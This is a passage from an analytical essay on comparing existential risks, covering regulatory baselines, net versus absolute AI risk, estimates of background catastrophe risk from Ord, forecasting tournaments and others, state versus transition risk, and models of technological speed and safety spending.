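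The version of OMB's Circular A-4 now in force dates from September 2003. John D. Graham introduced it to senior officials in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* as the standard for economically significant rules, generally those with an annual effect of at least $100 million. OMB issued a new version in November 2023, but in January 2025 the White House ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Joseph Cordes still supports an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). Both versions use a no-action baseline, so it makes little difference here which one is in force.

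For AI, the no-action baseline depends on who is deciding. If a government is considering a ban on further development, "no action" means that companies carry on, so the baseline is a world with advanced AI. In the first column of the worked example, building AI adds 2.9 points of risk, so a permanent and fully effective ban would remove 2.9 points. The choice of baseline doesn't change the size of the difference, but it changes who bears the burden of proof. An agency has to justify its rule against doing nothing, so doubt about the numbers tends to favour letting development continue. If companies needed permission to build AI, the same doubt would count against them.

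Critics of net figures can point out that they depend on an uncertain background estimate. How much they do depends on what AI does to the other dangers. Suppose the AI risk is exactly 10% and a successful transition cuts the background risk *b* to an eighth of its former level, as in the first two columns of the worked example. The net risk in percentage points is then

10 + 0.9 × (*b*/8) − *b* = 10 − 0.8875*b*

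with *b* also in percentage points. If the background risk is 2%, building AI adds 8.2 points of danger. If it is 20%, building AI removes about 7.8 points. The sign changes at a background risk of about 11.3%, and few people could say with confidence which side of that line the world is on. If AI leaves the other dangers alone, however, the formula becomes 10 − 0.1*b*, and the net risk only falls from 9.8 to 8 points over the same range. The background estimate matters most to people who expect AI to remove other dangers, and they have to defend it with the most care.

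A net figure also doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose the background risk is 11.3%, spread evenly over the century, so that the net risk of building AI now is zero. For someone with forty years left to live, the chance of facing a catastrophe would be about 4.5% without AI and 10.5% with it. A lower risk for people born later would offset that increase.

Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed a vocabulary for such exchanges in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book they edited eight years before Circular A-4. They call the danger a policy is meant to reduce the target risk, and sort its side effects by the kind of harm and the people affected:

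| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

A net figure is a fair summary of a risk offset. In a risk transfer, the total can stay the same while some people become much less safe, so Graham and Wiener also want decision-makers to consider which groups bear the risks and when. They recommend looking for "risk-superior" options, which reduce both the target risk and the side effects of addressing it. An analyst who compares only two courses of action can easily miss such an option.

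### Building now, later or never

There are two gaps in the argument that people should build AI now because AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and a world without AI carries a 50% risk over the next century. Scott Alexander gave roughly these figures in 2023, although his 50% also covered severe social decline and he explicitly declined to draw that conclusion.

The 20% is the absolute risk from AI alone, so it can't be compared directly with the 50%, which is the total risk without AI. The arguer has to add the other dangers that remain after AI arrives. If AI leaves those dangers unchanged, they cause a catastrophe in half of the 80% of cases where the world survives the transition, and the total risk with AI is 60%. Building AI is safer than never building it only if a successful transition cuts the other risks from 50% to below 37.5%, since 20% + (80% × 37.5%) = 50%.

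The second gap is that the argument compares building AI now with never building it, and leaves out building it later. This gap remains even if AI would remove every other danger. Suppose the 50% comes from an equal chance of catastrophe each year over a century. Then a ten-year wait carries about a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, because the chance of avoiding one for ten years is 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933. The table assumes that any successful transition reduces the other risks to zero.

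| Choice | Total risk over the century |
|---|---|
| Build now, at 20% transition risk | 20% |
| Wait ten years, transition risk still 20% | 25.4% |
| Wait ten years, transition risk down to 10% | 16% |
| Never build | 50% |

A person can accept both the 20% and the 50% and still prefer to wait. Waiting ten years is worthwhile if it reduces the transition risk from 20% to less than about 14.3%. But after about 32 years the cumulative background risk would reach 20%, so a longer delay would be worse than building now even if it made AI perfectly safe. If the other dangers will take decades to become serious, a short wait is less risky than the table suggests.

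The risk of never building belongs in the calculation if a temporary ban might become permanent. Suppose a ban lasts ten years and lowers the transition risk to 10%, but has some chance of never ending. Its total risk is an average of 16% (if it ends) and 50% (if it doesn't), weighted by the chance of each. The ban is still safer than building now as long as the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 12%. A supporter of building now could reasonably argue that the chance is higher, but that would be an argument about politics, which the original comparison of 20% with 50% doesn't cover.

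### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as these have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Aaronson's threshold is the level of risk from AI he would accept, but some readers took it for his estimate of the actual risk. One commenter distinguished the two, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%, so Aaronson's own threshold should have led him to oppose AI development.

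When another writer asked why he thought the risk was only 2%, Aaronson replied that the answer depends on the question. Even before AI, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe this century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. His figure of about 2% was for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central role in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

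Taken alone, those last two figures imply a net risk of about zero or slightly below. But Aaronson also wrote that the overall chance of existential catastrophe had certainly not fallen with the rise of AI, and that AI might bring more uncertainty and volatility. The statements are compatible if AI also makes some other catastrophes more likely without being their central cause.

The Faust parameter looks like an absolute limit, much like the 1 in 10,000 for industrial hazards. But its value depends on what would happen if people refused the bargain. Suppose that a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, and that in a world with no other dangers someone would accept exactly a 2% risk for the answers. A 98% chance of a future with the answers is then worth as much to that person as a certain future without them. If the bargain also changes the background risk from *b* to *r*, the largest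 acceptable risk *p* satisfies

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) = 0.98 × (1 − *b*)

If the other dangers stay the same, *p* is still 2%. If the bargain cuts them from 8% to 1%, *p* rises to 8.9%, and if it cuts them from 20% to 2.5%, *p* rises to 19.6%. The person's curiosity is the same in all three cases. Aaronson's definition mentions only the answers, so the 2% figure may be based on the assumption that nothing else changes. But some of humanity's greatest questions are presumably about how to prevent wars and pandemics, so the answers could reduce the other dangers.

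The threshold would fall if people could learn the same answers later at less risk, because the only benefit of taking the greater risk now would be learning them sooner.

### Matching the figure to the question

| Question | Figure to use | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI meet a safety standard? | Absolute risk | A limit fixed in advance |
| Which danger should get attention first? | Relative risk, with both percentages | The other danger over the same period |
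| Should anyone build advanced AI? | Net risk | A specified world that never builds it |
| When should it be built? | Total risk for each possible date | The totals for the other dates |

A single company needs a different comparison when it sets its own safety policy, because its competitors may build advanced AI anyway. For humanity as a whole, someone who wants to state a net risk could use a sentence like this one, with invented numbers:

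> If developers build advanced AI by 2030 and do about as much safety work as they do now, the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause over the next hundred years is about 11% (range 5–22%). If a treaty instead limits every developer to late-2026 models for the whole period, the probability is about 8% (range 4–16%). Building advanced AI therefore adds about 3 percentage points (range −9 to +16).

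The central figures are rounded from the first worked example. The ranges come from varying the AI risk between 5% and 20% and the background risk between 4% and 16%, assuming that a successful transition always cuts the background risk to an eighth of its original level.

The difference ranges from −9, if AI is fairly safe and the rest of the world is dangerous, to +16, if AI is dangerous and the rest of the world is fairly safe. Subtracting the low ends from each other and then the high ends would give +1 to +6, which is far too narrow.

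## Estimating the risk in a world without advanced AI

The worked examples used invented background risks of 8% and 20%, and the choice between them determined whether building AI made the century safer. For the actual background risk, fossils and craters constrain the part that comes from nature fairly well, but that part is tiny. Nearly all of the risk comes from technologies that are new or don't exist yet, and estimates of it rest mostly on people's judgement.

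### Natural risk

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's long survival to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together. A list of natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, can't provide such a limit because it may omit a hazard that nobody has thought of.

If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, which gives a tighter but less certain bound. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about two million years old. Applying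 the same one-in-ten standard to that record gives the best-known bound, 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

A genus can survive while species in it die out, so the two-million-year record is weaker evidence about our own species than its length suggests. But other fossils point to similar rates. The median species of hominin (humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, those lifespans imply a yearly risk between about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. One high estimate for mammals implies a yearly risk of 1 in 560,000, which would make the best-known bound slightly too tight. Most of the mammal estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect are lower.

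One problem with this argument is that nobody could observe a record of their own extinction. Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can date its fossils, so a long record of survival might reflect good luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk were high, the species that survived to develop science would usually have done so quickly. Suppose the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 1,000 and developing science takes a million years on average. Most species would die out first, and the few that developed science would typically do so within about 1,000 years. Their records would be short, whereas ours is at least 200,000 years long.

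In the simplest version of the model, science arrives by chance in a single step. If that step is extremely rare, the term e^(−μ*t*) becomes (1 + μ*t*)e^(−μ*t*), and the bound weakens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 52,000. For the two-million-year record, the same formula weakens the bound from 1 in 870,000 to about 1 in 510,000.

The reply fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If every species needed about 195,000 years, for example, we could infer almost nothing about the risk from humanity's 200,000-year record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

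More seriously, the bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that early humans were not. An asteroid too small to threaten hunter-gatherers could wreck global supply chains, or a government could mistake its impact for a nuclear attack. The survival record is also evidence only about extinction, since our ancestors had no advanced civilisation to lose. Even so, modern conditions would have to multiply the natural risk about a hundredfold to bring it to 1% a century.

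Human-made extinction risks could easily be much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Using those odds, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than 250 times the 1-in-870,000 bound on annual natural extinction risk.

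### Toby Ord's estimates of human-made risk

People have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years and with genetic engineering for about fifty, and these records are far too short for the same method. The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked on the survival study. He estimates the probability that each danger causes an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The table leaves out his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI. The running total combines each risk with those above it, assuming they are independent.

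| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| All natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.12% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.22% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.32% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.6% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 5.6% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 8.7% |

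The last three rows supply almost everything. McAleese combines them by multiplying the chances of escaping each one:

1 − (29/30 × 49/50 × 29/30) = 8.4%

He rounds this to 8% and notes that it is close to Ord's 10% for AI. The result depends only moderately on the assumption that the three dangers are independent. If the same reckless or unlucky worlds tend to suffer all three, the combined figure is lower, but it can't fall below 3.3%, the largest single risk. If the dangers never overlap, it is 8.7%.

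Ord's figure for nuclear war is much smaller than the chance that a nuclear war happens. He knows of no scientifically established way that an all-out war with present arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would end civilisation permanently. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that climate modellers disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. One team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, though even that would leave billions of survivors. Another group's model of nuclear war produces less soot and milder effects.

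About three-fifths of Ord's non-AI risk comes from the "other" and "unforeseen" rows. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) lists what "other" covers: dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Aird was surprised that Ord rated this group about twenty times as dangerous as nuclear war. The unforeseen row is even harder to check, because nobody can examine the mechanism of an unidentified danger, but leaving it out would mean assuming that science will produce no new way to destroy civilisation. In 2024, four years after Ord's book, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", which would use mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life and might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

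Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the three largest were all off by that much in the same direction, their combined risk would be about 3% or 24% instead of 8%. Aird thinks even a factor of three sounds too confident for some of these dangers. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high, and two other researchers call the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low.

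Specialists surveyed in 2008 put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6, which includes AI. But Aird points out that such estimates could agree because people anchor on one another's numbers.

The table is an imperfect measure of background risk for two reasons. Ord estimated the risks for the century he expected, in which advanced AI may well arrive and affect the other dangers. He also assumed that humanity would make a serious effort to reduce existential risks, and thought the total would be about twice as high without it. Someone whose baseline is a world that bans AI but neglects every other risk should therefore use a figure higher than 8%.

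In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judges that the existential risk from climate change has fallen. The world is no longer heading for the highest emissions scenario, and climate scientists have narrowed their estimate of the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range lowers the risk estimate without anyone having made the world safer, because it reflects better knowledge of a danger that was always smaller than people feared.

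Ord thinks nuclear risk has risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major US–Russian arms treaty, and the loss of a donor that had supplied about 45% of funding for nuclear risk reduction. He sees no clear direction in pandemic risk. Vaccine development has become much faster, but governments spent disappointingly little on biodefence after Covid, and risky research on pathogens continues. He gave no new numbers because, he said, he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much.

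### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's estimates can't show how much informed people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure and narrow that disagreement through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in relevant fields or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the process. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the task.

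The organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they needed different incentives from those of an ordinary forecasting contest. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
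|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI, and that neither group could persuade the other even after months of argument and millions of words. Superforecasters have the better record, but it comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years. Experts know the subject, though their estimates may be biased upward because people who already worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of it.

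Subtracting the first row from the second (3% for the experts and about 0.6% for the superforecasters) doesn't give the background risk, partly because the figures are medians. Suppose three forecasters put the risk from AI at 1%, 3% and 5%, and the risk from everything else at 5%, 1% and 1%. Ignoring overlap, their totals are 6%, 4% and 6%. The median total minus the median for AI is three percentage points, but the median for everything else is 1%. The experts on AI were also only some of the experts in the tournament, so the two medians in the experts' column may describe different groups.

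Even for a single forecaster, the remainder is the chance that something else causes extinction in a world that will probably have advanced AI. In the first worked example, subtraction would give 0.9% instead of the true 8%, because AI had removed most of the other dangers. If AI made pandemics or wars more likely, subtraction would give too high a figure. The same problems affect the medians from the institute's 2026 panel.

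Forecasts of extinction also leave out part of the background risk. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so a permanent dictatorship or an unrecoverable collapse that left more people alive would not count. Forecasts of mass death, on the other hand, include too much. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance to a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, about forty times Ord's figure for a nuclear existential catastrophe. The two estimates can both be right, because humanity could recover from the catastrophe the superforecasters were asked about.

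Forecasts on the site Metaculus fall between those of the two groups. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 its users' mean probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Unlike medians, means from the same people can be subtracted, which would leave about 2% for all other causes. But that 2% is also a forecast for a world in which advanced AI probably arrives.

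### Pessimistic estimates and social decline

In 2023 Scott Alexander gave a probability above 50% that, without AI, humanity would within a hundred years "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". He thought the most likely outcome was that people would kill themselves with synthetic biology. Failing that, he expected stagnation, rising totalitarianism and falling birth rates to impoverish the world and ruin its institutions. He also assumed that a ban would cover genetic enhancement, the only other technology he thought could change humanity's course as drastically, so his baseline may exclude more than AI.

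Ben Millwood, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, found Alexander's passage alarming and "wildly more pessimistic" than his own view. He didn't offer a percentage of his own, but asked for better research because it would be very important to know whether Alexander was right. That seems a fair response, since Alexander published his figure without a calculation.

The 2023 event is also much broader than an existential catastrophe. Venezuela's economic collapse drove millions of people abroad, but the country still exists and could recover. A similar collapse worldwide would be an existential catastrophe only if the decline became permanent. If, for illustration, 20 of Alexander's 50 percentage points were for extinction, 30 were for severe decline, and one decline in ten proved permanent, the background risk would be 23%.

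In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander gave narrower figures for a 30-year pause in AI development: a 5% chance that people destroy themselves with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons, and 5% through some kind of social decline. He called these "fake numbers", invented so that he could take the danger seriously. Together they come to about 14%. If the danger continued at the same rate for a century, the total would be 40%, so he was not much more optimistic than in 2023.

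The nuclear figure alone would be about 16% a century, more than 150 times Ord's estimate. Alexander may think a nuclear war is far more likely to wipe out humanity than Ord does, or his "destroy ourselves" may include wars from which people could recover. Anyone who uses his 5% in a calculation about existential catastrophe has to decide which he meant.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that progress could stall because new ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers can't keep growing. If it stalled after people learned to make terrible weapons but before they learned to defend against them, humanity would remain exposed for as long as the stagnation lasted. The economist Robin Hanson expects falling fertility to shrink the world economy and nearly halt innovation, perhaps for centuries. He thinks insular groups that still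 have many children, such as the Amish, could eventually replace today's dominant culture.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the first worry precise with a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has yet happened. Writing δ for the hazard rate, the probability of surviving to time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−∫δ d*s*), with the integral running from 0 to *t*

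They assume that if technology stops advancing, δ stays fixed at some positive value. The integral then grows without limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. They compare this to repeatedly returning the world to its condition in 1924 and making it relive the next century's nuclear standoffs.

Over a given finite period, however, the risk depends entirely on δ. The first five rows of Ord's table come to 0.32% a century, or about 3% over a thousand years of stagnation. At the rate implied by Alexander's 2026 figures, the chance of a catastrophe in a thousand years would exceed 99%. Stagnation could even reduce the risk in this century, because a world that stopped inventing things would never face some of the dangers in Ord's last two rows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this possibility for technologies that are dangerous mainly while people are developing them.

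Falling population adds very little extinction risk by itself. If every generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, it would take about fifty generations, or some 1,500 years, for eight billion people to fall below the tournament's threshold of 5,000, and the birth rate would have to stay low throughout. The argument that depopulation is dangerous therefore depends on what happens to research and institutions in the meantime. Anyone who includes stagnation in an estimate should also state whether it counts as the catastrophe itself or only prolongs exposure to other dangers. Under Bostrom's definition, permanent stagnation counts as a catastrophe.

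### From a century to a year

These estimates cover different periods, so comparing them requires a common unit. If the probability of catastrophe over a century is *P* and the danger is the same every year, the yearly risk is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/100)

Dividing *P* by 100 is nearly as accurate when *P* is small. For 8.7% it gives 0.087% a year, and the correct figure is 0.091%. For 50% it gives 0.5%, well below the correct 0.69%, because the risk in later years applies only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

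| Estimate, spread evenly | One year | Ten years | A century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, upper bound from *Homo* | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Ord's non-AI risks | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| Alexander 2026, three dangers | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Alexander 2023, taking "over 50%" as 50% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 50% |

Spreading the risk evenly over time is reasonable for asteroids, but it can be badly wrong for Ord's estimates. Most of the risk he estimates comes from engineered pandemics and from technologies that don't exist yet, and a weapon that nobody can build until 2060 poses no danger in 2030.

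If the dangers in Ord's last three rows all began thirty years from now and then stayed constant for the rest of the century, the total would still be 8.7%. But the risk over the next ten years would be only about 0.03%, nearly thirty times less than the table gives. After the thirtieth year, it would jump to about 1.3% a decade. The actual risk probably follows a pattern between these two, because laboratories can already make some pathogens more dangerous.

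The timing of the risk matters a great deal to anyone assessing the downside of a short delay to AI. In 2023 Alexander expected the forms of social decline to take a few generations to reach a crisis, so much of his 50% falls in the later decades. His 2026 figures, by contrast, put about 14% in the first thirty years. Extending them to 40% over a century assumes that the world gets neither better nor worse at handling such dangers.

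### A range for the background risk

If the baseline is a world in which a treaty holds AI at the models of late 2026 while biotechnology keeps advancing, a reasonable range for the probability of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years is about 1% to 25%, with Ord's 8 or 9% as a central figure. This is a range of judgements, and nobody can attach a statistical confidence level to it.

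The low end suits a forecaster who agrees with the critics about engineered pandemics and assigns little probability to catastrophe from unknown technologies. Cutting Ord's pandemic estimate to 1 in 300 and dropping his last two rows gives about 0.7%. The high end is close to the 24% that comes from tripling his three largest risks. A forecaster would go much higher only if they believed that social decline would often be permanent, or that nuclear war is far more likely to end civilisation permanently than Ord thinks.

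Better estimates of the familiar dangers would hardly narrow the range. Tripling the risks from nuclear war and climate change would add only 0.4 percentage points to Ord's total, while removing the row for unforeseen risks would subtract about three. The range also includes 11.3%, the background risk above which building AI reduced the overall risk in the earlier example.

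## Separating risks that grow with time from risks of a transition

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which are present every year, from step risks, which arise once, when somebody builds a particular technology.

A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids are the standard example. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that, unless people learn to deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Bostrom compares this to a soldier who is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he keeps his head above the parapet. He also counts the danger of a great war as a state risk, because it continues for as long as the world's governments have no authority above them.

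A step risk, or transition risk, comes from passing from one condition to another. For instance, crossing a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. The standard example is the creation of the first superintelligence. Bostrom argues that if it happens quickly, the danger depends on how well people have prepared and hardly at all on whether the process takes twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

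If a state risk has a constant hazard rate *h* and a transition has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe over *T* years that include the transition is

1 − (1 − *p*)e^(−*hT*)

The length of the period affects only the second factor. A longer wait adds state risk, but it changes *p* only if people use the time to make the transition safer or if conditions get worse.

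Toby Ord draws the same distinction in *The Precipice*, where he uses the term "transition risk". Andy Fitch, who interviewed him about the book, summarized the practical difference by saying that people need to deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible. Ord described the present era as a narrow ledge between a cliff face and a drop. Someone walking along it faces both kinds of risk, because dawdling prolongs the exposure and hurrying makes a slip more likely.

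In 2014 Bostrom thought the state risk was low. He considered an existential catastrophe within a decade very unlikely if technology stayed frozen at its current level, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and could allow much better preparation for later transitions. Ord's non-AI estimates, spread evenly over time, imply a risk of about 0.9% during such a delay.

*Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of an alien civilisation, so something must stop almost all stars from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a hostile superintelligence, which would spread just as visibly. Amodei concludes that people should worry more about dangers that come before AI, including unknown ones.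 But the obstacle may lie in the past, for example in the origin of life. A commenter pointed out that an AI could also destroy its makers without ever colonising space.

### Which technology should come first?

Superintelligence might protect people from other new technologies. For this reason, Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it should arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which people could use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help prevent a nanotechnology disaster. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it and then face the risks of superintelligence as well.

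Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a risk *p* and the transition to nanotechnology a risk *q*. If a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risks are:

- Superintelligence first: *p*
- Nanotechnology first: *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*

With *p* at 10% and *q* at 5%, the totals are 10% and 14.5%. The argument still holds if superintelligence is by far the more dangerous technology. With *p* at 30% and *q* still at 5%, the totals are 30% and 33.5%. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to minimise the overall risk.

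The calculation assumes that *p* is the same whenever superintelligence arrives, but by 2014 Bostrom saw "several quite strong reasons" to expect *p* to fall over the coming decades. Researchers would have longer to learn how to control a superintelligence, and countries might become better at cooperating. In the first example, facing nanotechnology first becomes safer if the extra time cuts the AI risk from 10% to below about 5.3%, since 5% + (95% × 5.3%) is about 10%.

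An easier challenge might also be useful practice. Bostrom mentions that nanotechnology or synthetic biology might force people to build better institutions, which would then help them handle superintelligence. He also notes complications, such as nanotechnology making computers faster.

Speeding up AI protects against the transition to another technology only if it changes which arrives first. Open Philanthropy's *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking* gives the example of advanced AI due in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology, due in 2060. AI would already come first, so getting it in 2045 would give no additional protection against that technology. It would still shorten the exposure to continuing dangers such as nuclear war.

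There may also be more than one dangerous transition even if AI comes first. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop every technology now foreseeable, including advanced weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that very rapid AI progress could bring. If a single well-controlled superintelligence had these technologies, the argument for meeting AI first would still hold. But if many governments and companies had comparable AI, several dangerous transitions could arrive within a few years of one another. In 2014 Bostrom claimed that superintelligence would eliminate risks such as war and technology races, at least if it formed a "singleton", a single authority with no rival.

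### Changing the order without hurrying AI

Suppose nanotechnology is due in 2045 and superintelligence in 2050. Speeding up AI by six years would reverse the order but give safety researchers six fewer years to work. Delaying nanotechnology by ten years would also reverse the order, without reducing their time. Delaying AI to 2060 and nanotechnology to 2065 would give them ten more years, but it would also add ten years of state risk.

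Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a paper Bostrom published in 2002. For pandemics, the approach could mean supporting vaccines while discouraging tools that make pathogens easier to engineer.

Policy can influence when a technology arrives, who controls it, and what protections exist by then, even if somebody will develop any feasible technology sooner or later. A common objection is that cutting a technology's funding is futile because somebody will develop it anyway. Bostrom observes that scientists almost never make this argument when a government proposes to increase their funding.

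Technologies that depend on one another are harder to deal with. Some people hope to reach machine intelligence safely through whole brain emulation, copying a human brain in software. Bostrom warns that the research this requires might first produce AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's values, which he thinks could be more dangerous than ordinary AI. Slowing biological research while AI advances could run into a similar problem, because better AI would make that research easier.

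### What happens if all technology speeds up together

Bostrom also imagined a lever that makes technology and political institutions develop faster while daily life continues at its usual pace. He thought state risks alone would be a reason to pull it, provided a safer era lay ahead and people had a realistic chance of reaching it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this point mathematically.

Let *A* be the overall level of technology, and suppose that the hazard rate δ depends only on *A*. A level may include both dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). *X* can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability.

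Technology passes through each level once, so the same total can be added up level by level:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ (δ(*A*) / *Ȧ*) d*A*

The first integral is over all future time, and the second is over all technology levels from today's upwards. *Ȧ* is the speed of progress when technology reaches level *A*, so 1/*Ȧ* is the time spent at that level per unit of technology. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk from that level.

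Suppose that if technology keeps advancing at its present speed, the world will spend 50 years at levels of technology with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, then 100 years at levels with a rate of 0.2% a year, after which the danger becomes negligible. The table shows what happens if all technology advances twice as fast.

| Chance of catastrophe | Present speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 4.9% | 7.2% |
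| Within 100 years | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| Ever | 22.1% | 11.8% |

Faster progress nearly halves the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, but it raises the chance of one in the first fifty years because the more dangerous levels arrive sooner. A forecaster who stops at fifty years would reach the opposite conclusion about whether faster progress is safer from one who sets no time limit.

If the hazard never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. A temporary acceleration can make it happen sooner but can't make it more certain. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible by making the hazard fall faster. For example, a hazard proportional to 1/*t* adds up to infinity over time, but one proportional to 1/*t*² has a finite total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in slides from January 2025 that people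 who care mainly about the near future may still have reason to slow technology down.

The result also holds only if technology stays ahead of its old schedule. If it jumps ahead for a while and later returns to that schedule, the world spends more time at the levels it reached early, and total risk may rise.

### Safety spending in a richer world

None of this shows that more advanced technology will eventually be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. The planner might ban risky methods of production or pay for services such as pandemic detection. *A* now also measures the most that people could consume, *x* is the share of it they actually consume, and the hazard rate is

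δ = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

With *x* fixed, new technology always makes the world more dangerous. At first the planner accepts this, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose is worth more. Past a certain point the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard can start to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

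A positive chance of permanent survival depends on two conditions:

- β must be greater than α. This means that if people kept their consumption fixed and put all additional income into safety, the world would become safer.
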